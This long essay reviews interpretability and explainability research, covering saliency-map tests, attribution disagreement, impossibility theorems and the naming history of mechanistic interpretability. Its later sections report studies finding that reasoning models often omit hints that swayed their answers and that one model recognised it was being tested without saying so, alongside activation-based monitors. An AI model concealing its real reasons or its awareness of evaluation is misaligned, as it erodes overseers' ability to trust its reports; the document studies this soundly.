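### Whether saliency maps depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing just because it highlights what a person would look at. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all.

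In one test, researchers replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked backwards until nothing the network had learned was left, which took 17 stages for the largest network. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned.

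In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images. Their example was CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

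| Method | How it marks pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | By which regions support the answer in the last layer that keeps the image's layout | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | Failed |
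| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Multiply the pixels by a gradient or an average of gradients | Mixed |

The mixed results show how an observer can misread a saliency map. After several stages of randomisation, people could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard program that outlines objects without a trained model. Its pictures looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

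Later work weakened the case for using the tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise scores excellently on these checks, because two random patterns hardly resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are randomized. For example, if the early layers do not respond to the grass behind a bird, the later layers cannot use it, whether trained or random, so the map should leave the grass blank in both cases.

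Binder and colleagues then blurred the image regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the classifier's output fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the earlier ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation also clearly beat both. Several of the researchers had helped invent it, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise is mathematical and anyone can check it.

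Researchers still use the tests, though more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the randomisation test only as a complementary check and cites Binder and colleagues' objections. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. "Necessary" is too strong if Binder and colleagues are right that a good method can fail them for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Nobody has overturned the finding that a map looking plausible is no evidence that it describes the model.

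### When explanations of one decision disagree

Many explanation methods give each feature a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to one output. LIME's coefficients are one example. Another popular method, SHAP, adds features to a baseline case one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

For the loan applicant, the baseline could be someone with low debts, no missed payments and a long-held job, for whom the invented network's output is 0.20. High debt adds 0.10 to the output if there is no missed payment and 0.40 if there is one. Each situation occurs in half of the orders, so high debt gets the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives the missed payment 0.19 and the new job 0.06. The three numbers add up to 0.50, the difference between the applicant's 0.70 and the baseline's 0.20.

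LIME gave these features 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06. The two methods rank the features the same way but give them different values, and neither shows that debts and missed payments matter mostly in combination.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often such methods conflict. They interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models as part of their jobs. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. All but one said the amounts that different methods assigned to features were not directly comparable. They worried instead about methods that chose different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the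 refusal and another counted it against.

The researchers then compared six methods on two tables of data, a collection of news articles, and a set of images. For the news classifier, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important, and most pairs of methods placed fewer than one word in ten at the same rank. On images, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for whole regions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 for individual pixels.

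On the two tabular datasets, disagreement was also about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger. This fits Rudin's worry, because each method has more to leave out when the model is more complicated. However, two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different things. The gradient shows how a small change to the input would affect the output, while SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far away.

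Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to settle disagreements between explanations or did not know how to settle them, though this figure is based on only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it is worrying that so few mentioned faithfulness.

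*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more. That would keep a lender from sending contradictory letters, but explanations can agree without being faithful to the model. For the loan network, LIME and SHAP agree on the ranking, and both leave out the interaction.

More recent evidence suggests that feature rankings are more stable than attribution amounts. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting a continuous feature, such as age, into bins. The rankings barely changed, but in some conditions up to 94 percent of cases had a large change in their SHAP attribution even though the predicted class stayed the same. A letter that lists reasons in order would therefore be less affected by binning than one that gives percentages.

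### What mathematicians have proved about attributions

The experiments do not show whether a better method could solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, is unreliable for some of the questions people use them to answer.

Methods in this family have two properties. They are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline:

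Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, f(x) is the output for the case being explained, and E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline cases. The methods are also linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on the function of that feature.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
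- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood while following a simple bent line outside it. Moderately large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

A model with one feature shows why the proof works. Suppose a network predicts default from income alone. Its output for the applicant is 0.70 and its average output for the baseline is 0.40, so completeness fixes the attribution of income at 0.30. If she earned slightly more, her predicted risk would fall in one such network and rise in another. Both networks can have an average of 0.40, because their outputs for people with very different incomes can offset the difference near hers. She therefore cannot learn from the 0.30 whether earning slightly more would lower her predicted risk.

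The theorem generalises this example. If the answer has to hold for every model of that type, anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour can do no better than guess. This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature, then checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network.

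SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, LIME and the gradient sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model's behavior near the input. On images, no method did much better than chance, but the test was harsh because it measured the effect of single pixels, which few people need to know. The tabular results are more damaging because lenders and hospitals use SHAP on this kind of data.

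Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a way out, which is to ask the model directly. If nobody knows whether a feature matters, software can change it at random and see whether the output moves. Provided that the output cannot jump too abruptly, the chance of detecting a real effect after n tries is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the software may change the feature, ε is the smallest effect that matters and L limits how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five tries give a 92 percent chance. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. For ten features changed together, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 tries for over 90 percent. This is slow but reliable, and it works on a black box after training. The theorem thus counts against compressing a network into a few numbers, not against learning about it from outside.

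Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for more methods in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. People can read a small tree directly, so a SHAP explanation of one loses information that the tree itself shows. A true counterfactual still gives the applicant information about one alternative application, though almost none about any other. The researchers also worked out conditions under which explanations become informative, most of which limit how complicated the model can be.

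Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, on rankings that stay the same when a model is retrained. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are closely correlated. Retraining can then produce two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. It can avoid this error only by declaring a tie, which means it no longer puts every feature in order. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it by computer.

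They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values, which cuts reversals to below 1 percent and shows interchangeable features as tied. But the average describes a group of models, and a refused applicant wants to know about the one that refused her, which may actually have relied on income.

This instability also affects transparent models. Lasso is a readable linear method that drops unneeded features, and Caraker and colleagues show that it can give all the credit to one of two correlated features. A lender that retrained such a model might truthfully attribute a rejection to income in January and to the debt ratio in February. Transparency would guarantee that each explanation was accurate, but the reason given could still be an accident of training.

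### Whether people do better with a transparent model

Whether explanations help people is a separate question from whether they are faithful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two studies of whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The maps did not help in one study and helped only slightly in the other. If transparent models helped much more, the case for distinguishing "interpretability" from "explainability" would be stronger.

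Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw all the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but they chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction in nearly all cases. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model.

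The transparent model with two features was the easiest for participants to simulate, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than those of the black-box model with eight features. Doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included apartments for which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it valued every bathroom equally. The table shows how well people corrected the mistake.

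| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole United States | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected the mistake less without the warning, with no significant difference with it |

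Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. People busy with the weights may not have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. The effect of the warning supports this, and so does the performance of people who saw all eight weights, who in the first two experiments were the worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating prices. DARPA's program likewise found that explanations could hinder users.

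These results are a problem for the view that transparency is the same as understanding, because predicting what a model will do is a different skill from knowing when to overrule it. The participants had a complete and perfectly faithful account of a simple model. They predicted its outputs better than anyone else, so they understood it best by the forward simulation test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. But they were worse at noticing when the model was wrong, which is what a loan officer or a doctor most needs to do.

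Defenders of transparent models have several good answers. The hidden model came with no explanation, so the experiments do not show that an explained black box would have done better. A saliency map or a list of SHAP values might have distracted people just as much. The participants were lay people recruited online, who had a few minutes to learn about one model. The harm disappeared with two simple changes, a warning and a request for the person's own estimate first.

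The best answer is that the researchers relied on the model's transparency to design the test. They could read its weights and see that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Someone checking the model before release could use the same weight to find and correct the fault, so that buyers would not have to. Transparency helped people who had time to study the model but hindered some who had to use it quickly. A claim that a model is "interpretable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and for what task.

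### Language models that state their own reasons

Madsen and colleagues expect new approaches to replace the two camps. Developers could design models so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure, or train models so that their explanations become faithful. They could also build models that produce an explanation together with the answer, as large language models already do when they write out their reasoning before they answer.

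Such text is not a surrogate, because no second model imitates the first. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can shape the answer rather than simply follow the decision. But the network also carries out billions of calculations for each word, and these never appear in the text. The reasoning may therefore omit what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint caused a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek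 R1 in 39 percent. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Suppose a lender used such a model and a clerk's note on the file read "probably refuse". The model might refuse the applicant because of the note, but give a sensible explanation about her debts that doesn't mention it. She would have no way to tell, but the lender could find out by running the application again without the note, the same method Chen and colleagues used.

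The percentages describe models from early 2025, which newer ones have replaced, and they depend on the kind of hint. A model can also easily leave a simple hint out of its text, because it can use the hint without writing anything down. When a model has to write out the steps to complete a long calculation, the text probably has to contain more of what determines the answer.

Stated reasoning does well on two of the four questions, because it concerns one decision and an ordinary reader can follow it. On timing, it fits neither camp. It leaves the question of faithfulness open, which readers can easily forget when the reasoning is fluent, just as they can when a saliency map outlines the bird.

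### Which differences are of kind

The answers to three of the four questions differ only by degree. Before training, developers can do as much or as little as they choose to prepare a model for explanation, as the black box trained to suit post-hoc methods shows. An explanation can cover one application, a group of similar ones or every possible case. And a model can be clear to a statistician, partly clear to a clerk and meaningless to an applicant.

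Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since one surrogate can match a network better than another. But the three rules differ in kind from a LIME letter, a saliency map or a language model's stated reasons, because the rules are the procedure that decides the case, while the others only describe a model. An auditor may have to check that the lender really uses the rules, but not how well they approximate the procedure. The descriptions could be wrong even if everyone read them correctly, so someone has to test them against the model.

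This difference is narrower than the one between Madsen and colleagues' two camps. Attention weights are part of a network's procedure, but the claim that they show which words mattered is a description that needs testing like any other. The findings of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts after training, are also descriptions that need testing. People can read only part of Rudin's prototype networks. How much of a system people can read directly is a matter of degree, and most modern systems are partly readable.

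A description that has passed demanding tests may also help people more than a procedure they can read but not absorb. The apartment buyers could read the procedure, but it was a one-line warning that helped them notice its mistake.

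## Whether the terms follow research communities

Engineers who label the neurons of a loan network could publish their work as "interpretability" or as "explainable AI". They might choose the term that fits what they have built, or the one their colleagues, conferences and funders already use.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If the two terms mark a conceptual difference between methods, researchers should call rule lists "interpretable" and surrogates "explainable" wherever they publish and whoever funds the work. If usage instead follows research communities, the term should depend on the venue and the funder, so both methods would be "explainable" in a DARPA project and "interpretable" at a workshop on interpretability.

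A fair test compares the terms used for the same method in different communities, or for different methods in the same community. Counting each community's most common term can't show whether the terms follow communities or methods, because communities also specialise in methods. If one conference publishes mostly rule lists and prefers "interpretable", while another publishes mostly saliency maps and prefers "explainable", both hypotheses fit equally well.

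Both can also be partly true. Gunning and Aha set out DARPA's reasons for preferring "explainable", but a team could use the word when applying for DARPA funding without agreeing with those reasons.

### Counts of the two words

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, compared conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields: language processing (ACL), neural networks (NIPS, now called NeurIPS), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). They searched for "explain" or "explanation", "interpret" and "compreh", and adjusted the counts so they could compare years and conferences.

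Doran and colleagues found that cognitive scientists used "explain" and "explanation" far more than researchers in the other fields did. They did not plot "interpret" because its pattern was similar. This similarity is evidence against a simple split between these fields, because a split should have made "interpret" rare where "explain" was common.

This evidence is fairly weak, though. The search would count a paper that explains a proof in its appendix, or one about how people interpret an ambiguous sentence. The data also end in 2016, the year DARPA announced its program, so they can't show whether the program changed anyone's vocabulary.

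Doran and colleagues also looked at which words were unusually common within 20 words of "explain" or "explanation". These included "features", "examples" and "words" in language processing, "methods", "algorithms" and "results" in the neural-network papers, and "participant", "task" and "effect" in cognitive science. The fields were therefore using the same terms to discuss different things.

Most later counts don't show whether the terms follow research communities, because the researchers combined both terms in one search. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* found more papers at NeurIPS than at any other conference it covered, with large jumps in 2018 and 2020, but it counted explainable AI and interpretable machine learning together. Frasca, La Torre and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Explainable and interpretable artificial intelligence in medicine*. Their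 search of the Scopus database returned 26,951 results, but that total doesn't show which word was more common in medicine.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), which analyses a collection of papers up to the end of 2022, notes that the usual definitions of XAI research include any paper on how to explain AI, even if its authors never use the term. The collection's largest growth spurts outside computer science came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. These dates fit the idea that DARPA's program spread interest in the subject, but they don't show that it spread the term.

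*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) searches for the two terms separately. For interpretability, it looks for "interpretability" or "interpretable" in titles and the corresponding phrases with "machine learning" in abstracts. The search for explainability works the same way but also includes "XAI". A paper called "Interpretable rule lists for XAI" would count under both terms. These searches can track the labels' popularity, but they don't record what method each paper used, so they can't separate the method's effect on the choice of term from the community's.

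*Position* (2026) may be the best starting point for a proper test. This survey covers papers from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. It applies the same true-or-false questions to every paper, such as whether the paper claims to test the faithfulness of its explanations, which 56 percent did on average. Other questions cover whether the paper is mainly about saliency maps, mechanistic interpretability or models other than neural networks. Adding a question about which word each paper uses would let the researchers compare how well method and venue predict the answer.

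The survey calls all of this work "explainability research", including mechanistic interpretability. Evidently, researchers can publish at the same conferences as the people they survey and still choose a different general term.

### What specialists say the words mean

Unlike a count, interviews can show what people mean by the words. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, researchers contacted 94 specialists in language processing and interviewed 15 of them between December 2023 and September 2024. Five worked at universities and ten in industry.

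Ten of the 15 participants connected interpretability with the model itself, and ten connected explainability with its outputs, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one put it. Seven considered the two terms interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have connected interpretability with the model itself.

These interviews are some of the best evidence that the two terms mark a conceptual difference, because people from nine countries and many different employers drew the same contrast. They separated a model's inner workings from its outputs, whereas Rudin separates readable models from explained black boxes. By the interviewees' definition, engineers who take a finished neural network apart to see how it works are doing interpretability research.

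The participants from industry used the terms more consistently than the academics. This is some evidence against the community hypothesis, that researchers in one field pick up the same usage from each other. But there were only five academics, so two or three unusual answers would be enough to produce the difference.

The interview format may have exaggerated the contrast. The interviewers sent their questions in advance and asked participants to define and differentiate the two words, which encourages them to draw a distinction that they may not make at work. The interviewers did not compare the answers with the words participants use in their own papers or product descriptions. They later used "explainability" for both.

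Frasca and colleagues, writing about medicine, give nearly the opposite definitions. They connect explainability with recognising a system's parameters and understanding what each node stands for, and interpretability with seeing cause and effect. This could be a difference between communities, but they took both definitions from a single earlier source, so it may only show how a definition spreads through citation.

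### Workshops, conference tracks and project titles

The workshops of 2016 and 2017 seem at first to show a clear split. Lipton's workshop at ICML was on human interpretability, while Biran and Cotton's was on explainable AI and took place at IJCAI, a general AI conference.

The two workshops' subjects overlapped much more than their names did. At the interpretability workshop, Lipton covered post-hoc explanation as well as transparency, and Goodman and Flaxman announced their "right to explanation." At the explainable AI workshop, Biran and Cotton discussed models people can read directly.

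People on one side also applied their own term to the other side's work. Gunning and Aha's list of "XAI-related" workshops included some at ICML and NeurIPS as well as IJCAI. Doran and colleagues quoted Lipton's complaint that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, then described his paper as a call to advance explainable AI research. They presented their own paper as a response to that call.

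Conferences can also establish a word by naming a track after it. ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, have had a track for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020, according to *From Insights to Actions* (2024). A researcher with a new way to explain a language model's outputs would naturally submit it there. Yet the interview study calls the same field "explainable natural language processing", so usage varies even within this discipline.

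A funder's choice of term seems to have a stronger effect. At least nine of the 11 development projects in DARPA's program had "explain", "explainable" or "explanation" in their titles, judging by the headings in Gunning and Aha's article. One of the nine was UT Dallas's project on decision trees and related models. Rudin would call a small decision tree interpretable, but the UT Dallas team called its models "A New, Deep Explainable Representation".

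The exception is Texas A&M, whose project title included the phrase "Harness the Interpretability of Shallow Models". The team applied "interpretability" to the simple models it used to explain complex ones, much as Rudin would. The UT Dallas team used the word similarly in its project description, which proposed using "interpretability as a bias" to learn more readable models. Both teams chose the word for its meaning in their technical descriptions, even where the title used the funder's term.

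### One method under three names

The Raytheon BBN team in DARPA's program built a system that answers questions about images and video. Individual neurons in its networks correspond to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When a picture activates these neurons, the system can use their labels to produce a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It can also highlight the parts of the picture that activated the most influential neurons, retrieve similar cases from its training data and explain why it rejected other answers. Gunning and Aha cite a 2015 paper by Bolei Zhou and colleagues for the matching of neurons with concepts.

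Two years later, Zhou co-wrote *Network Dissection* with David Bau, Aditya Khosla, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba. They too matched parts of image-recognition networks with concepts, by measuring how closely the regions that activate each unit overlap with regions people have labelled. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which also had researchers on the Raytheon BBN team. But their paper's subtitle is *Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations*.

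Doran and colleagues used another term, citing *Network Dissection* as an example of "comprehensible" AI. By this they meant a system that accompanies its output with words or pictures that let users work out how the input led to the output. They kept "interpretable" for systems whose mathematics users can study and understand, and doubted that deep networks would qualify for most users. They illustrated the difference with a doctor, who explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level signs but can take a colleague through the technical reasoning.

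Three groups therefore used three terms for closely related work. This fits the community hypothesis, particularly since Zhou's research appeared under both main terms.

But the two projects also had different purposes. *Network Dissection* measures how closely a network's units match human concepts, which mainly interests researchers. The Raytheon BBN system gives reasons to someone who has asked a question. In the loan example, a table of neurons and their labels would help the lender's engineers interpret the network, while software that turned the table into a letter would explain the decision to the applicant. The two projects' choice of terms would therefore also follow from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' contrast between passive interpretability and active explainability.

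DARPA's projects can't show which of these reasons mattered more, because DARPA required every development team to build an explanation interface. Every team therefore had both a funder that used the word "explainable" and an audience for explanations. A better comparison would be a DARPA-funded study of neurons with no interface, or an explanation interface built without DARPA funding.

### How mechanistic interpretability works

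Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal parts, is the largest apparent exception to Rudin's usage. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) illustrates the approach with a language model that reads the sequence A B A B A and predicts B next. The model contains attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads find an earlier A, and others attend to the B that followed it. Researchers call this mechanism induction heads.

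Researchers check such an account by changing values inside the network. In one technique, activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other and see how the output changes. For instance, the lender's engineers might suspect that one unit passes information about missed payments to the rest of the network. They could run the refused applicant's data through the network but give this unit the value it has for the same application without the missed payment. If the output fell from 0.70 to 0.36, the network's output for that other application, the unit would carry the whole effect of the missed payment in her case.

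LIME could not produce this result because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. But activation patching, like LIME, is a separate method that researchers apply after training. In Rudin's terms, the network is still a black box, and the engineers are explaining it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that anyone who uses "interpretability" for research on such networks implicitly dismisses Rudin's distinction. In their account, machine-learning researchers abandoned the distinction when they rejected the argument against explaining black boxes, partly because models designed to be readable often perform less well. If so, the choice of word was partly practical. Researchers who studied large language models had no readable alternative that worked nearly as well, so they had little use for a word that applied only to readable models.

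### How the field got its name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles on "circuits" that he and other OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. A circuit is a group of network components that together perform a specific task. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most machine-learning researchers at the time associated "machine learning" with image classification and "interpretability" with saliency maps. Doubts about saliency maps were growing, partly because of tests such as those by Adebayo and colleagues. Olah has confirmed that he added "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

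Olah used "mechanistic" to distinguish his approach from post-hoc methods. He took "interpretability" from his colleagues, who already used it for the whole subject, including those methods, so he was not choosing between it and "explainability".

Several of the OpenAI researchers moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and turned from images to language. In 2021 they defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer a network's detailed computations, as a programmer might turn a program's machine code back into readable source code. But researchers in language processing had been studying the inside of language models since about 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers did not build on this work. They published mostly on blogs and internet forums until mid-2023, so many of the older group didn't know they existed.

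Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people now use the term in four ways:

| Use | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models |

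The two technical uses support the concept hypothesis because they depend on what researchers do, while the cultural uses support the community hypothesis. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field shows how hard it was to draw a technical boundary. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but did not count the paper he credited for it as mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

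The label also attracted money and students. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Many newcomers joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, a concern these charities shared. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, established language researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic, partly to take part in the discussion. The methods stayed much the same while the name changed, as the community hypothesis predicts.

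Saphra and Wiegreffe document their history well, but they do not count papers. They also assigned researchers to the two communities by professional networks and background, so it is unsurprising that one of their four uses depends on who the authors are. Evidence about a single method avoids this problem. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal values to see whether those values contain certain information, such as whether a word is a noun. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers used probing long before mechanistic interpretability existed, but that people now often classify it as mechanistic.

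Even so, only the adjective changed in this case. The language researchers who first used probes belonged to a community that already used the word "interpretability". The history is strong evidence that people call research "mechanistic" for social reasons, but much weaker evidence about why they prefer "interpretability" to "explainability".

### Whether the search for mechanisms justifies the name

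People who defend the name on conceptual grounds can point to the field's aim. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes that aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. If the lender's engineers achieved this for the loan network, they would have an account of the procedure the network actually follows, rather than a surrogate that gives similar answers, though the account might be much longer than the three rules.

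On this view, it matters what people come to understand, not when they study the model. This agrees with most of the 15 interviewees, who tied interpretability to the model itself, and with Lipton, who counted some research on finished networks as a search for transparency.

The table compares what Rudin's contrast and the interviewees' contrast would predict with the words that researchers actually chose.

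| Work | Rudin's contrast predicts | The interviewees' contrast predicts | Word in the name or title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine (a readable additive model) | Interpretable | Interpretable | Explainable |
| UT Dallas's probabilistic logic models | Interpretable | Interpretable | Explainable |
| LIME | Explainable | Explainable | Both |
| Raytheon BBN's labelled neurons | Unclear | Unclear | Explainable |
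| *Network Dissection* | Explainable | Interpretable | Interpretability |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explainable | Interpretable | Interpretability |

The interviewees' contrast does better. It correctly predicts the names of *Network Dissection* and mechanistic interpretability, but fails for the two readable models. DARPA's funding can account for the UT Dallas title, but not the name of the Explainable Boosting Machine. The table covers six well-known cases rather than a random sample, so it can't show how often either contrast works in general.

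Saliency maps are a bigger problem for the conceptual defence. They concern individual outputs, so they would count as explainability research under the interviewees' contrast. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most machine-learning researchers before 2020 used "interpretability" to mean saliency maps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since adopted similar methods.

A search for mechanisms doesn't lead everyone to the same word either. NIST links mechanisms to explainability, so a researcher who followed its framework would have to call mechanistic interpretability "mechanistic explainability". The concept explains why the field's name makes sense to the people in it, but they could have called the same research "explainability" and defended that name just as well.

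### Laboratories that no longer aim for a full account

If researchers used the name "interpretability" mainly because they were searching for mechanisms, those who gave up that aim should have less reason to keep it. Recent events at two large laboratories come close to testing this. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now tries to solve practical safety problems directly and to measure its progress on them. The team kept the word "interpretability", calling its new approach "pragmatic interpretability".

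Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main long-term goal had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

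One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to detect problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Tools that translate this activity into text have proved more practical than a complete account of it. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

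Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe such a tool. It uses two extra language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The first takes a list of numbers from inside the original model and describes it in ordinary language.
2. The second reads only this description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
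3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original numbers.

A description that leaves out important information makes the numbers harder to reconstruct, so the first model learns to write informative descriptions. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole carries information about the numbers, but any sentence in it could still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped them find cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

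The descriptions are post-hoc explanations, since separate models produce them after training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also call them "explanations", but describe the tool as an interface for "interpretability". Miller and Molnar had used the two words in the same way.

DARPA's 2016 idea of training a second network to explain the first was similar to Anthropic's tool, but DARPA called it explainable AI. Anthropic's tool adds a safeguard that DARPA did not ask for, requiring its descriptions to contain enough information to rebuild the original numbers. Its explanations are better tested as a result, but they are still explanations. The difference in names is easier to explain by community than by concept, since Anthropic's team had called its work interpretability for years and kept the name when its methods changed.

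The tool still describes a model's internal activity and not just its outputs, which is enough to satisfy the interviewees' definition. A defender of the conceptual view could point to this, but it is a weaker claim than the one about mechanisms. A description of what a network represents at one moment doesn't show how the network computed that representation or how it will use it.

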